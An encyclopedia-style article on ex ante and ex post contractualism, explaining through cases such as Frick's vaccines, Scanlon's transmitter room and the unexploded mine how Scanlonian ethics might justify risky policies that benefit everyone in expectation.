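# Ex ante and ex post contractualism on risky policies that benefit everyone in expectation

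## What it means to justify a risk to each person

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong, due chiefly to the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that people owe it to one another to act in ways they can justify to each person affected. Scanlon published a first version in the essay "Contractualism and Utilitarianism" (1982) and the full theory in the book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The theory is fairly easy to apply when everybody knows what an act will do and to whom, but much harder when the act is risky. Suppose a government can adopt a policy that improves every citizen's prospects but may kill some or all of them. Beforehand, the government could truthfully tell each citizen that the odds are good. Some contractualists think this is enough to justify the policy, while others think the government must also be able to justify it to the people it kills.

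### Reasonable rejection

Scanlon's test applies to principles, meaning general rules about what people may do in a given kind of situation. An act is wrong if it would break any set of such principles that no one "could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*). Lying and stealing are wrong on this account because people can reasonably reject principles that permit them (Cohen 2015, *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism*).

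In Scanlon's theory, whether an act is wrong depends on whether someone could reasonably object to it, not on whether anyone does. An act can therefore be wrong even if its victim keeps quiet, and permissible even if someone objects unreasonably. Scanlon's people know their own circumstances, unlike the people in John Rawls's theory, the best-known modern theory of the social contract, who choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in it. Scanlon's people take account of others because they want to be able to justify themselves to them.

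Only personal reasons, those tied to "the well-being, claims, or status of individuals" in some position, count as grounds for rejection. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) quotes Scanlon's example of the Grand Canyon. There may well be a reason not to flood it whatever anyone's interests are, but that reason belongs to morality in a broader sense, not to what people owe each other. Personal reasons need not concern welfare, though. People can object to a rule that arbitrarily favours others simply because it is unfair, and a rule that assigns burdens by race gives its victims an objection they would not have to a lottery with the same burdens.

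People must also object on their own behalf. A member of a large group cannot reject a principle for being bad for the group as a whole. Philosophers call this the individualist restriction, and it rules out aggregation, the adding up of different people's gains and losses. Philosophers writing about risk usually call one person's objection a complaint, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose compared with the alternatives.

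Under the greater burden principle, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because of a burden on oneself if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts this among the essential elements of Scanlon's view. If a rule would make Ann lose a finger and every alternative would make Bob lose a leg, Ann cannot reasonably reject the rule. Writers on risk usually turn this into a procedure that identifies the strongest single complaint against each option and selects the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, calls the thought behind this procedure "one natural idea". The procedure simplifies Scanlon's view a little, because his wording covers only much greater burdens and some objections, such as unfairness, are hard to rank by size.

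Scanlon also excludes individual quirks by basing complaints on standpoints. A standpoint is a position, such as "someone who lives near the factory", together with the reasons that people in that position generally have. A man so contrary that warning signs draw him towards danger cannot reject a policy of putting them up, because people in general have reason to want them. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, stresses that a standpoint has no moral weight of its own. It represents real people whose identities nobody knows yet, and a standpoint that is certain to have no occupant does not count. Standpoints matter for risk because "the person whom this policy kills" is also one, and a government can be sure that someone will occupy it without knowing who.

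### The man in the transmitter room

Scanlon's best-known case involves no risk. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to go off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits.

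Jones has a complaint against a principle that lets the station wait, because he would suffer an hour of agony. Each viewer has a complaint against a principle that requires the station to rescue him now, because they would miss a quarter of an hour of football. Jones's complaint is far stronger than any one viewer's, and the viewers may not combine theirs, so the size of the audience makes no difference. It does matter to utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce. If Jones's agony is as bad as the combined annoyance of 100,000 viewers, an audience of 100,001 gives utilitarians a reason to wait.

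Most philosophers who use the case take the verdict as obvious, but Bertram (2006), in the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, thought the case failed as an appeal to common moral convictions. One reader replied that the case mixes two issues, because Jones needs rescue from a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, and people may care more about harms whatever they think about adding up different people's interests.

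Derek Parfit raised a more damaging objection to the individualist restriction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that Blue faces 100 days of pain, a great many other people face 10 days each, and a doctor can treat either Blue or all of the others. Most people would treat Blue, as the restriction requires. Now suppose that everybody faces 100 days, and the doctor can either spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone, Blue included, 10 days. The restriction still favours sparing Blue all 100 days, which Parfit found clearly wrong. He concluded that Blue has the better claim in the original case because she is so much worse off than the others, not because claims never add up. Jones is also far worse off than any viewer, so although Transmitter Room is good evidence that small annoyances do not add up to outweigh one man's agony, it is rather weak evidence for a general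 ban on aggregation.

### The separateness of persons

The deeper reason for the ban is what philosophers call the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. Someone who endures an hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache gains more than they lose. Jones would get nothing in return, because the pleasure would go to the viewers.

The idea became prominent in the 1970s as an objection to utilitarianism. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarians extend the way one person sensibly trades one part of life against another to a whole society, as if it were one person. Thomas Nagel had drawn a similar contrast between trade-offs within a life and trade-offs between lives in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick denied that any social entity makes a sacrifice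 for its own good. There are only individual people, and using one of them for the sake of others benefits only the others. Steuwer presents contractualism as the most systematic attempt to build a morality that respects this point, by having each person speak only for themselves.

### When nobody knows who will be harmed

Outside philosophers' examples, people seldom know what their acts will do. Fried (2015) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that virtually all unintended harm comes from ordinary conduct that imposes some risk on others. Even a man who points a gun at someone's head and pulls the trigger may have forgotten to load it, in an example of Fried's that Rüger (2018) quotes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

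A person's prospect under a policy is the set of outcomes it might bring them, with the probability of each. To calculate the person's expected welfare, we multiply how good each outcome would be for them by its probability and add the results. This calculation doesn't include anyone else's welfare. According to the *ex ante* ("beforehand") Pareto principle, if one option gives every person higher expected welfare than any other option does, we should choose it.

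Whether a contractualist should accept that principle depends on how to measure a complaint. Ex ante contractualists measure it by each person's prospects at the time of the decision, so the less likely a harm is to befall someone, the less it counts. Ex post contractualists measure it by how people fare in the outcomes, so a foreseeable victim's complaint has its full weight even if nobody can say who the victim will be.

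Suppose the water in a town of 100,000 people gives everyone a lifelong ache in the joints. The council can add a compound that cures the ache but kills one drinker in 10,000, at random and independently, and there is no other water. Say a healthy life has a welfare of 10, a life with the ache 9, and death 0. Each resident's expected welfare is 9 if the council does nothing and 0.9999 × 10 + 0.0001 × 0 = 9.999 if it adds the compound. The compound improves everyone's prospects, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. But about ten residents will die of it, and the chance that nobody will is roughly 1 in 22,000.

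| | Strongest complaint against adding the compound | Strongest complaint against doing nothing | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ex ante view | 0.0009 (a loss of 9, at odds of 1 in 10,000) | about 1 (an almost certain cure forgone) | Add it |
| Ex post view | 9 (the loss of a life with the ache) | 1 (a life with the ache instead of a healthy one) | Do nothing |

The people who die lose 9, not 10, because they would have had the ache without the compound. Rüger makes the same correction to the philosopher Johann Frick's much-discussed vaccine case, which has a similar structure.

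The two views disagree only because nobody knows who the ten vulnerable residents are. If a blood test had identified them in advance, each would face certain death and have an undiscounted complaint of 9 on either measure, so both views would require the council to leave the water alone.

An ex ante contractualist can tell a dead resident's family that the council did what was best for her, given everything anyone knew at the time. Rüger finds this argument "very seductive" but ultimately rejects it. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, an early defender of the ex post view, held that anyone whom a principle will harm has a complaint based on the full size of the harm, whether or not that person can be identified beforehand. Contractualists on both sides claim to respect the separateness of persons.

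The label "ex post" (afterwards) is a little misleading. As Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the relevant outcome is the one to expect if the policy goes ahead, not the one that actually follows. If the council added the compound and by a fluke nobody died, it would still have acted wrongly on the ex post view.

That leaves the question of how likely a death must be to count as foreseeable. Endörfer suggests that a harm is foreseeable when each of n people faces a chance of roughly 1 in n of suffering it, and equates this with a probability near one that somebody will. These two conditions differ when the risks are independent. If the compound has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing each resident of a town of 10,000, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent. Steuwer gives the same figure for forty million people who each run a risk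 of 1 in 40 million. In a hamlet of ten, the compound would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing anyone. Each resident's risk is the same in both places, and so is the ex ante verdict, but the ex post verdict may change with the number of people who drink the water. It may also change if the compound instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of poisoning the entire town at once, because there will then most probably be no victims, even though each resident's prospect is unchanged.

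The ex ante view also applies to policies that do not improve everyone's prospects. Endörfer discusses air travel, assuming for simplicity that the people under the flight paths never fly and gain nothing from those who do. Passengers' prospects improve only if the prospects of the people below get worse, so the case is competitive ex ante and the ex ante Pareto principle does not apply. Ten million people each face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. Ex ante contractualists still permit flying, because so small a risk gives a person a weaker complaint than a passenger's certain loss of mobility. But someone will almost surely be badly hurt, and on the ex post view that person's complaint outweighs any passenger's. Endörfer grants that a ban on flying is counterintuitive, and critics of the ex post view have emphasized such results.

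Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998 but had changed his mind by 2013, crediting an early version of Frick's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists now prefer the ex ante view or some mixture of the two, but the works it cites for this date from 2013 to 2015, and the debate has developed since. Rüger argued for an amended ex post view in 2018, and a year later Suikkanen proposed one on which people can also complain about having to live under a risk. Steuwer defends an ex ante view that gives priority to objective chances over what anyone knows, while Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why people injured by a permitted risk should get full compensation. In December 2025, Zameska still described the choice between the two views as a major debate.

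## The ex ante view: justify the policy by each person's prospects

Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defended the ex ante view with a vaccine case that many later writers have taken up. A virus will kill one million young children if nobody acts. Only one kind of vaccine can be produced, and every child will receive it.

With Vaccine 1, every child survives, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs, so they will all walk on crutches for the rest of their lives. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting no protection and dying, and each child's outcome is independent of the others'. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified by a peculiarity in their genes.

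About the same number of people die under Vaccines 2 and 3. Under Vaccine 3, exactly 1,000 die. Under Vaccine 2, the expected number of deaths is also 1,000, the actual number will very probably fall between 900 and 1,100, and the chance that nobody dies is practically zero. Frick compares each with Vaccine 1 in a separate case, while Rüger compares all three together.

For illustration, Rüger assigns a welfare of 10 to a healthy life, 8 to a life with one paralysed leg, and 0 to death. Every child's expected welfare is then 8 under Vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99 under Vaccine 2. Under Vaccine 3, it is 10 for most of the children and 0 for the 1,000 whose genes make the vaccine useless. On these figures, the strongest ex ante complaints in each pair are as follows.

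| Choice | Strongest complaint against the first | Strongest complaint against the second | Ex ante verdict | Ex post verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | about 2 (an almost certain chance of keeping the leg, forgone) | 0.008 (a loss of 8, at odds of 1 in 1,000) | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | 2 (full health forgone) | 8 (a life with a paralysed leg, lost) | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 1 |
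| Vaccine 2 or 3 | 0.01 (a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for a child whom Vaccine 3 would protect) | 9.99 (near-certain health, lost by a child whom Vaccine 3 will fail) | Vaccine 2 | Probably indifferent |

So Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. Ex post contractualists, who do not discount the deaths under Vaccine 2, prefer Vaccine 1 to both of the others.

The preference for Vaccine 2 only requires that a paralysed leg would reduce the value of a healthy life by more than a thousandth, so life on crutches need not be terrible. But if life on crutches has a value of 8, the ex ante Pareto principle would favour Vaccine 2 even if it failed 19 per cent of the time and left about 190,000 children dead, because each child's expected welfare would still be higher, at 8.1. Few parents would accept a 19 per cent risk of death to save their child's leg. If they are right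 to refuse, either a paralysed leg reduces the value of a life by much less than a fifth, or a small chance of disaster should be given more weight than it gets in expected welfare. An ex ante contractualist can accept either correction, because both concern what is best for an individual child.

In Frick's case the virus kills the children whom Vaccine 2 fails to save, whereas a compound in a town's water that poisons a few residents kills people who would otherwise have lived. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save might therefore accept the vaccine but object to the compound. Suikkanen supports Vaccine 2 by noting that most people think we may immunise children against serious but non-fatal diseases even when the vaccine itself may kill a few of them.

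### From one child to a million

Frick's main argument starts with a case in which only one child, Clara, has caught the virus, and her guardian must choose between Vaccines 1 and 2. Nobody else's interests are at stake, so the guardian should do whatever is best for Clara. Vaccine 2 offers her 9.99 and Vaccine 1 offers her 8, so the guardian should choose Vaccine 2.

Suppose a second child falls ill, with the same odds as Clara, and the vaccine is available for him too at no extra cost. As Steuwer points out, the two children have no competing claims. Vaccine 2 is the better bet for each, and neither child's prospect depends on what happens to the other. The same is true with a third child, or with a million. If every child had a guardian, all the guardians would ask for Vaccine 2, and none would have a reason to change their mind when another child joined the group. Frick concludes that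 contractualists should accept the ex ante Pareto principle.

If the government chose Vaccine 2, it could justify its choice to every family, including those whose children died, just as the council could justify its choice to the families of residents killed by its compound. If it chose Vaccine 1, it would have to tell a million children on crutches that it had rejected an option with better prospects for every one of them.

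Frick lets Clara's guardian use everything known about Clara, though neither the guardian nor anyone else knows whether the vaccine will work. Opponents of the ex ante view sometimes complain that it puts people behind an artificial veil of ignorance, but Frick, unlike Rawls, does not ask anyone to forget who they are.

Frick also uses Clara to challenge the ex post view. If she is the only patient, takes Vaccine 2 and dies, she has no complaint against whoever chose it for her. But if she is one of a million who take the same vaccine at the same odds, and she dies, ex post contractualists say her complaint is strong enough to rule the vaccine out. The only difference between the two cases is that in the second, so many others took the vaccine that somebody was bound to die. Frick objects that this makes one child's complaint stronger by appealing to what might have happened to other children,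 which the individualist restriction should forbid. He calls this aggregation across possible worlds, rather than the ordinary kind within one world. Ex post contractualists reply that a foreseeable victim has a full complaint whoever she turns out to be.

Steuwer gives a political version of the same argument. A pollutant in California's groundwater will make every resident lose the little finger of their right hand. A chemical would neutralise the pollutant but give each of the state's forty million residents an independent 1 in 40 million chance of dying. If the state government used the chemical, someone would be fairly likely to die, and ex post contractualists would object. But each county has its own water system and could decide for itself. Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, so the chance that anyone there would die is only slightly over 1 per cent. That may be low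 enough for an ex post contractualist to allow the chemical there and in every other county of similar size. Steuwer supposes that the larger counties split the decision among smaller authorities. Steuwer calls it absurd that every resident could then drink the same water at the same risk as under a state decision, with nobody having a good complaint against their county, although somebody would have had one against the state.

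An ex post contractualist can reply that Scanlon's test applies to general principles, and that a principle letting every county use the chemical would carry the same total risk as a decision by the state. The verdict then need not depend on which level of government decides. But the same reasoning applies to Clara's case. A principle that let guardians choose Vaccine 2 for lone patients would also, over enough patients, foreseeably lead to somebody's death. The ex post contractualist would then have to say that Clara's guardian also acts wrongly, which is much harder to believe than that the government does.

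Steuwer thinks the best reply to the single-patient argument is that a guardian's acceptance of a risk carries little weight if she would accept it only because she lacks some information. If one guardian were responsible for all million children, and some already carried a gene that makes the vaccine useless, she would know that the vaccine was bad for some of them, even though she couldn't tell which. Steuwer accepts the reply in such cases, but not when the outcome is a matter of real chance. There is then no hidden fact about any child, so even a guardian who knew everything about Clara would choose the risky vaccine for her.

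### Luckless and doomed children

Frick calls the children who die under Vaccine 2 luckless, and those who die under Vaccine 3 doomed. About the same number die in each group, of the same disease, but he thinks the doomed children have a much stronger complaint.

In the words Rüger takes from Frick, "we know that someone will die" with Vaccine 2, whereas with Vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die". Vaccine 2 is like a raffle before the draw, when we know that someone will win but don't know of any particular person that they will. The difference matters to Frick because the single-patient argument works for every child under Vaccine 2 but fails for 1,000 children under Vaccine 3. No guardian of one of these children would choose Vaccine 3 for her, and the government could not tell her parents that it had done what was best for her. Frick objects to the ex post view because its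 defenders treat the two groups of children alike.

Steuwer supports the distinction with a remark by the philosopher John Broome about fairness. When a good is scarce, whoever misses out has grounds for complaint, and the complaint is stronger if that person never had a chance of getting it. Steuwer applies this to harms. A child who dies had a very good chance of living. That chance does not make up for her death, but it does weaken her complaint against the people who chose the vaccine.

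He also cites a story from the Second World War told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of the planes would carry extra bombs and too little fuel to get back, and the other half would not have to fly. Half the pilots would certainly have died, but the overall death rate would have fallen from 75 to 50 per cent. The plan was rejected. Steuwer thinks the best explanation is that people object to dooming someone, even when it saves lives overall.

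Rüger doubts that the distinction is as important as Frick believes, and tests it with another vaccine, which is certain to fail 1,000 children whom nobody can identify. This case is hard for Frick because he defines probability solely by the available evidence and does not require the failures of Vaccine 2 to be random in any deeper sense. On his view, a child can therefore count as luckless even if her genes determined that the vaccine would fail her before anyone chose it, whereas Steuwer would call her doomed.

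### Lotteries that end in certain harm

The pilots' story also raises a problem for the ex ante view. If the base had picked the men for the one-way missions by lot, then before the draw the plan would have raised every pilot's chance of survival from 25 to 50 per cent. Each pilot would have had reason to want it, so the argument that supports Vaccine 2 seems to support the plan too.

Scanlon rejected the ex ante view in 1998 because of cases like forced medical experimentation. A rule might let the authorities choose a tiny minority of people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. Everybody would gain from the medical knowledge, and each person's chance of being chosen would be very small. The rule could easily improve everyone's prospects, but it is plainly wrong to experiment on people against their will.

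Frick answers with what he calls the Decomposition Test. When a policy involves a series of separate acts, Frick holds that each act must be justifiable to each person at the time when somebody performs it. Drawing lots for the experiments may pass. But later a doctor has to start hurting a particular unwilling patient, and by then the policy no longer improves that patient's prospects, so it fails at that stage. Vaccine 2 passes because once a child has had the injection, the rest depends on her body and the virus. Nobody has to decide to go ahead after learning which children will lose out. Steuwer uses the same test to reject the one-way missions, since somebody would have to order particular men into planes that could not bring them home. Suikkanen points to discussions related to Frick's test by James Lenman and Rahul Kumar.

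I find no way of making the test free of cost, a critic might say, and the pilots show why.

Three quarters of the pilots die under the ordinary missions, and only half would have died under the plan. Rejecting the plan therefore leaves every pilot with worse odds before the draw than he could have had, which is Frick's objection to Vaccine 1. An ex ante contractualist can reply that people must justify their acts at the time they act, and that good odds last week don't justify an act to a man who is now sure to die. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the ex ante Pareto principle to single acts rather than whole plans. Two policies that give everyone the same odds at the outset can then differ in whether they are permissible.

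### Kumar, Lenman and Scanlon's change of mind

The single-patient argument works only when a policy improves everyone's prospects. It cannot justify air travel to Jeb, an Amish farmer in one of Kumar's examples, who never flies and loses his left arm to debris from a passing aircraft. A guardian who cared only about Jeb would not have let planes fly over his farm.

Kumar reaches an ex ante verdict by looking at the general rules for an activity. As Endörfer reports, Kumar distinguishes two kinds of personal reason for rejecting a rule. The first concerns the benefits and burdens a person can expect if the rule permits the activity, and the second concerns what it means to permit a type of conduct, whatever its consequences. Someone might object in the second way to a rule that let airlines skip safety inspections to save money, because it would treat the people on the ground as not worth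 the expense. Kumar grants that people under the flight paths have an important reason to object to the risk. He thinks a rule can meet their objection if it requires airlines to take due care and gives anyone who is hurt a claim to compensation. Since people have good reason to want the benefits of air travel, they cannot reasonably reject such a rule.

Kumar measures risks by frequencies, meaning how often a harm befalls members of some group. According to Suikkanen, Kumar starts from the risks everyone runs as a member of the general population, and allows that some people run additional risks as members of narrower groups. The choice of group can greatly affect the measured risk. Jeb's risk from falling debris is tiny if we count him as a member of the public, and larger if we count him as someone who lives under a busy flight path.

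Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, began from the idea that people can reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may impose on them directly. He found it hard to say what "directly" means, partly because he saw no adequate defence of the traditional view that it matters morally whether an agent intends a harm or merely foresees it. On Suikkanen's account, Lenman lets people object after the event, when they know what has happened to them, but they must object to the act as the agent understood it at the time. The parents of a child who died would therefore have to object to the government's giving her something that would very probably save her life, which is a weak objection despite her death.

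Suikkanen borrows another of Lenman's examples, in which Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's life and the gun does not fire. Smith is unhurt but can still complain about what Jones did. The example supports treating the risk itself as a ground for complaint, but it does not show that the risk is the only ground when the gun does fire. Suikkanen thinks that if Smith had been killed, he would have had two complaints, one about the risk and a much stronger one about his death.

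Scanlon moved towards the ex ante view during a debate about responsibility. He had explained the moral importance of having had a choice by the reasons people have to want one. Alex Voorhoeve objected with an example, and Zofia Stemplowska responded on Scanlon's behalf. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) argued that the problem in Voorhoeve's example lay in how contractualists take account of risk, not in this account of choice. He departed from his earlier work by holding that the risk of harm should sometimes count ex ante and not ex post. Suikkanen lists him among the defenders of the ex ante view, but his claim is weaker than Frick's because "sometimes" allows for cases in which the victim's actual fate decides the matter.

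Other defenders also do not claim that the ex ante view covers all of the ethics of risk. Aaron James recommended the view in 2012, but had to answer the worry that it amounts to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, applied it to public health, where saving the most people can conflict with helping those most at risk. He found that the view matches common intuitions in many such cases, however one interprets the probabilities, but that it may be impossible to reconcile with all of those intuitions. Frick accepts that when rescuing one trapped miner would lead to enough deaths in later accidents, contractualists must also draw on other moral principles.

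## The ex post view: justify the policy to whoever is harmed

Ex post contractualists often begin with Unexploded Mine, a case that Sophia Reibetanz Moreau published in 1998 and Suikkanen quotes. After a war, a mine remains in a field near a village, and nobody knows where in the field it is. A hundred labourers are about to till the field, and one of them is certain to hit the mine. They will work far enough apart that it can injure only that person. Only one villager is able to remove the mine, but she is weak and the weather is bad, so she will catch pneumonia if she goes out. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as her pneumonia.

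If the harm of the pneumonia is 1 and the harm of the injury is 10, then on the ex ante view the villager has a complaint of 1 against having to go out, because she is sure to fall ill. Each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of injury and so a complaint of only 0.1 against her staying in bed. She may therefore stay in bed, a conclusion most people find hard to believe. On the ex post view, the injured labourer's complaint of 10 easily outweighs hers.

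The ex ante verdict also depends on the size of the workforce. With five labourers, each would have a 1 in 5 chance of injury and a complaint of 2, so the villager would have to go out. With more than ten, she could stay at home, even though the explosion would be just as certain and as bad.

An ex ante contractualist could let complaints add up and so require her to get out of bed. Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, criticises a version of the view, related to Frick's, on which the right act minimises the sum of the complaints that are strong enough to count. A hundred complaints of 0.1 come to 10, so the labourers' complaints would outweigh hers if 0.1 is strong enough. But contractualists set out to avoid adding up complaints, and ex post contractualists reach the same verdict without doing so.

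### Why the name should not matter

Reibetanz Moreau thinks ex ante contractualists discount the labourer's complaint for a morally irrelevant reason, which is that nobody knows who he is. Philosophers call this the argument from irrelevant information. The villager knows that if she stays in bed, some labourer will suffer an injury of 10. Both sides agree that if she also knew it would be Tom, she would have to count his complaint at 10. But she would learn nothing from his name about how badly he will be hurt or how much he would gain if she went out, so not knowing it is no reason to count the complaint at 0.1.

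She could truthfully tell Tom afterwards that his odds had been good, but the same is true of the ninety-nine labourers who went home unhurt, and none of them needs a justification.

The argument is about how strong a single victim's complaint is. Zameska reports that some philosophers also want ex post contractualists to treat cases alike if the statistical losses are equal.

Reibetanz Moreau applied her reasoning only where somebody is sure to be hurt. Where this is uncertain, she discounted the harm by its probability. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, objects that this makes her view a hybrid, ex post in some cases and ex ante in others. Suppose there is only a 99 per cent chance that the field contains a mine. Each labourer's risk falls only from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. But if we discount by each labourer's own odds, the strongest complaint drops from 10 to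 about 0.1, and the villager is permitted to go back to bed.

In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka avoids this jump by discounting a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, rather than the chance that any particular person will. In the uncertain minefield, the complaint is 9.9. Rüger defends a related rule. For each way things might turn out, we multiply the strongest complaint against a policy by the probability of that outcome. We add up the results and choose the policy with the lowest total. On either proposal, an ex post contractualist no longer has to say how likely a death must be before it counts as foreseeable, because a less likely death counts for less.

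### Certain loss and the case of Clara

In reply, Frick challenges the premise that the victim's identity is irrelevant. He identifies a possible argument for it, which he calls the argument from certain loss. According to this argument, the unlucky child in the mass vaccination can press her complaint at full strength because it was certain that somebody would bear the burden.

Frick answers the argument from irrelevant information by comparing Clara, the lone patient, with a child who dies in the mass vaccination. Suikkanen explains that, to distinguish the two, ex post contractualists must say that the second child has a complaint because someone else would have died even if she had been lucky. Frick concludes that this fact cannot strengthen her complaint because it is about other children, so the argument has lost its support.

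Otsuka's and Rüger's proposals let us measure the difficulty. On the earlier figures, a child who dies loses 8 and a child who is left on crutches loses 2. If Clara is the only patient, the complaint against the risky vaccine is 0.008, so the guardian should choose that vaccine. As more children join her, the chance that at least one will die goes up. With 287 children, that chance is just under 25 per cent and the complaint is just under 2. With 288, the complaint is just over 2, and the safe vaccine becomes the right choice for all of them, although no child's prospects have changed.

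Sune Holm, a Danish-based philosopher, answered Frick in 2018 by questioning the claim that Clara has no complaint.

Clara lacks a complaint only if we discount her death by its improbability, and the two sides disagree about whether to do that. Holm suggests that an ex post contractualist can separate a wrong decision from a wrong act. The guardian was right to decide on the risky vaccine, because Clara was very likely to live. But if she dies, she may still have a full complaint, and giving her the vaccine may have been the wrong act.

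With a million children, the government can be practically certain that the vaccine will leave some child with a full complaint, so it should decide against the vaccine. The other children make it predictable that somebody will have such a complaint, but they don't make the dead child's complaint any stronger.

Holm also notes that Frick's picture of one child dying in another's place fits the minefield but not the vaccine. In the minefield, there will be one explosion, and if Tom misses the mine somebody else will hit it. With the vaccine, the children's outcomes are independent, so one child's survival does not cause another's death.

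This is a good answer to the charge of asymmetry, but it implies that a guardian who weighs the evidence perfectly will still act wrongly about once in every thousand such cases. That fits awkwardly with a theory on which wrong acts are those that break principles nobody could reasonably reject, since no guardian could follow a principle of giving the vaccine only when it will work. Holm concludes only that the ex post view remains viable.

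Rüger has a different answer to Frick's charge that ex post contractualists aggregate across possible worlds. Nobody suffers the sum of many people's headaches, but when we add up many people's small chances of dying, we get a larger chance of a death that one person would suffer in full. He sees no reason for contractualists to object to adding up chances in this way. An ex post contractualist can then defend the switch at the 288th child on the grounds that each extra child makes a victim more likely, which we can't tell from one child's prospects alone.

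### Deciding as one would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the ex ante Pareto principle. Their first example is the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision on whether to recommend routine mammograms for all women aged 40 to 49. The tests and any follow-up would cause every woman some small or moderate physical and psychological harm, but screening would also catch some cancers early and save some lives. The Task Force judged that, for each woman not known to be at unusually high risk, the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits. It recommended against routine screening, accepting more early deaths among women with undiagnosed cancer.

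Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve put no figures on these costs and benefits, but work out their argument in a simpler case. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines, and both children will get it. The equal medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The risky medicine leaves one child with excellent vision (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each child has an equal chance of either outcome.

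| Medicine | Child | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal | Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Risky | Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

The utilities reflect what an ideally rational guardian would choose for the child's sake alone, so they already account for any reasonable caution about risk. The gamble is therefore worth taking for each child, and the ex ante Pareto principle favours the risky medicine.

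Teresa could tell each child that his own guardian would have made the same choice with the same information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian's agreement is worth little if it depends on ignorance. Suppose Teresa knows the medicine will cure Adam and leave Bill severely impaired, but Bill's guardian thinks the odds are even and asks for it. Teresa could not justify her choice to Bill by citing his guardian's mistaken request. Nor could she if she shared the guardian's ignorance but could easily have found out the truth. They argue that she should want the advice of guardians who know how things will turn out.

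She cannot get that advice, but she can work out what would follow from it. One guardian would want the risky medicine and the other would want the equal one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa rightly cares about inequality as well as total welfare, and that if she knew who would end up worse off, she would give the equal medicine for that child's sake, whether it was Adam or Bill. So she already knows what she would choose with full information, and they think it irrational to choose anything else. Their principle is that if we would rightly rank two options the same way in every state of the world that might be actual, we should rank them that way now.

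The principle does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake. If Adam were the only patient, a fully informed Teresa would give him the risky medicine in one state and the equal medicine in the other, so she cannot know in advance which she would choose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not object to giving him the medicine with the better prospects. The same reasoning applies to Clara, so ex post contractualists have a principled reason to treat her differently from a large group.

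Strictly speaking, Frick's own mass vaccination case also falls outside the principle. The children's outcomes are independent, so there is some chance that all of them will survive, in which case a fully informed government would choose the risky vaccine. The chance is smaller than 1 in 10^434, but ignoring it requires a further principle about near certainties, and accepting the original principle doesn't commit an ex ante contractualist to that one.

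### Does the argument need a concern for the worse off?

It does need one in the case of Adam and Bill. The risky medicine gives a total of 1.65 whichever child is lucky, and the equal one gives 1.6. A utilitarian in Teresa's place would therefore choose the risky medicine with or without full information, which satisfies both the principle and ex ante Pareto.

More surprisingly, so would a contractualist who measures complaints only by what people lose. The lucky child, whichever he is, would lose 0.2 if Teresa gave the equal medicine, while the unlucky one would lose only 0.15 if she gave the risky one, so the stronger complaint is against the equal medicine. The same is true in every case of this kind with two people and even odds, because the gamble improves their prospects only if the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. To reach Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's verdict, a contractualist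 must give extra weight to a complaint because the person making it is worse off.

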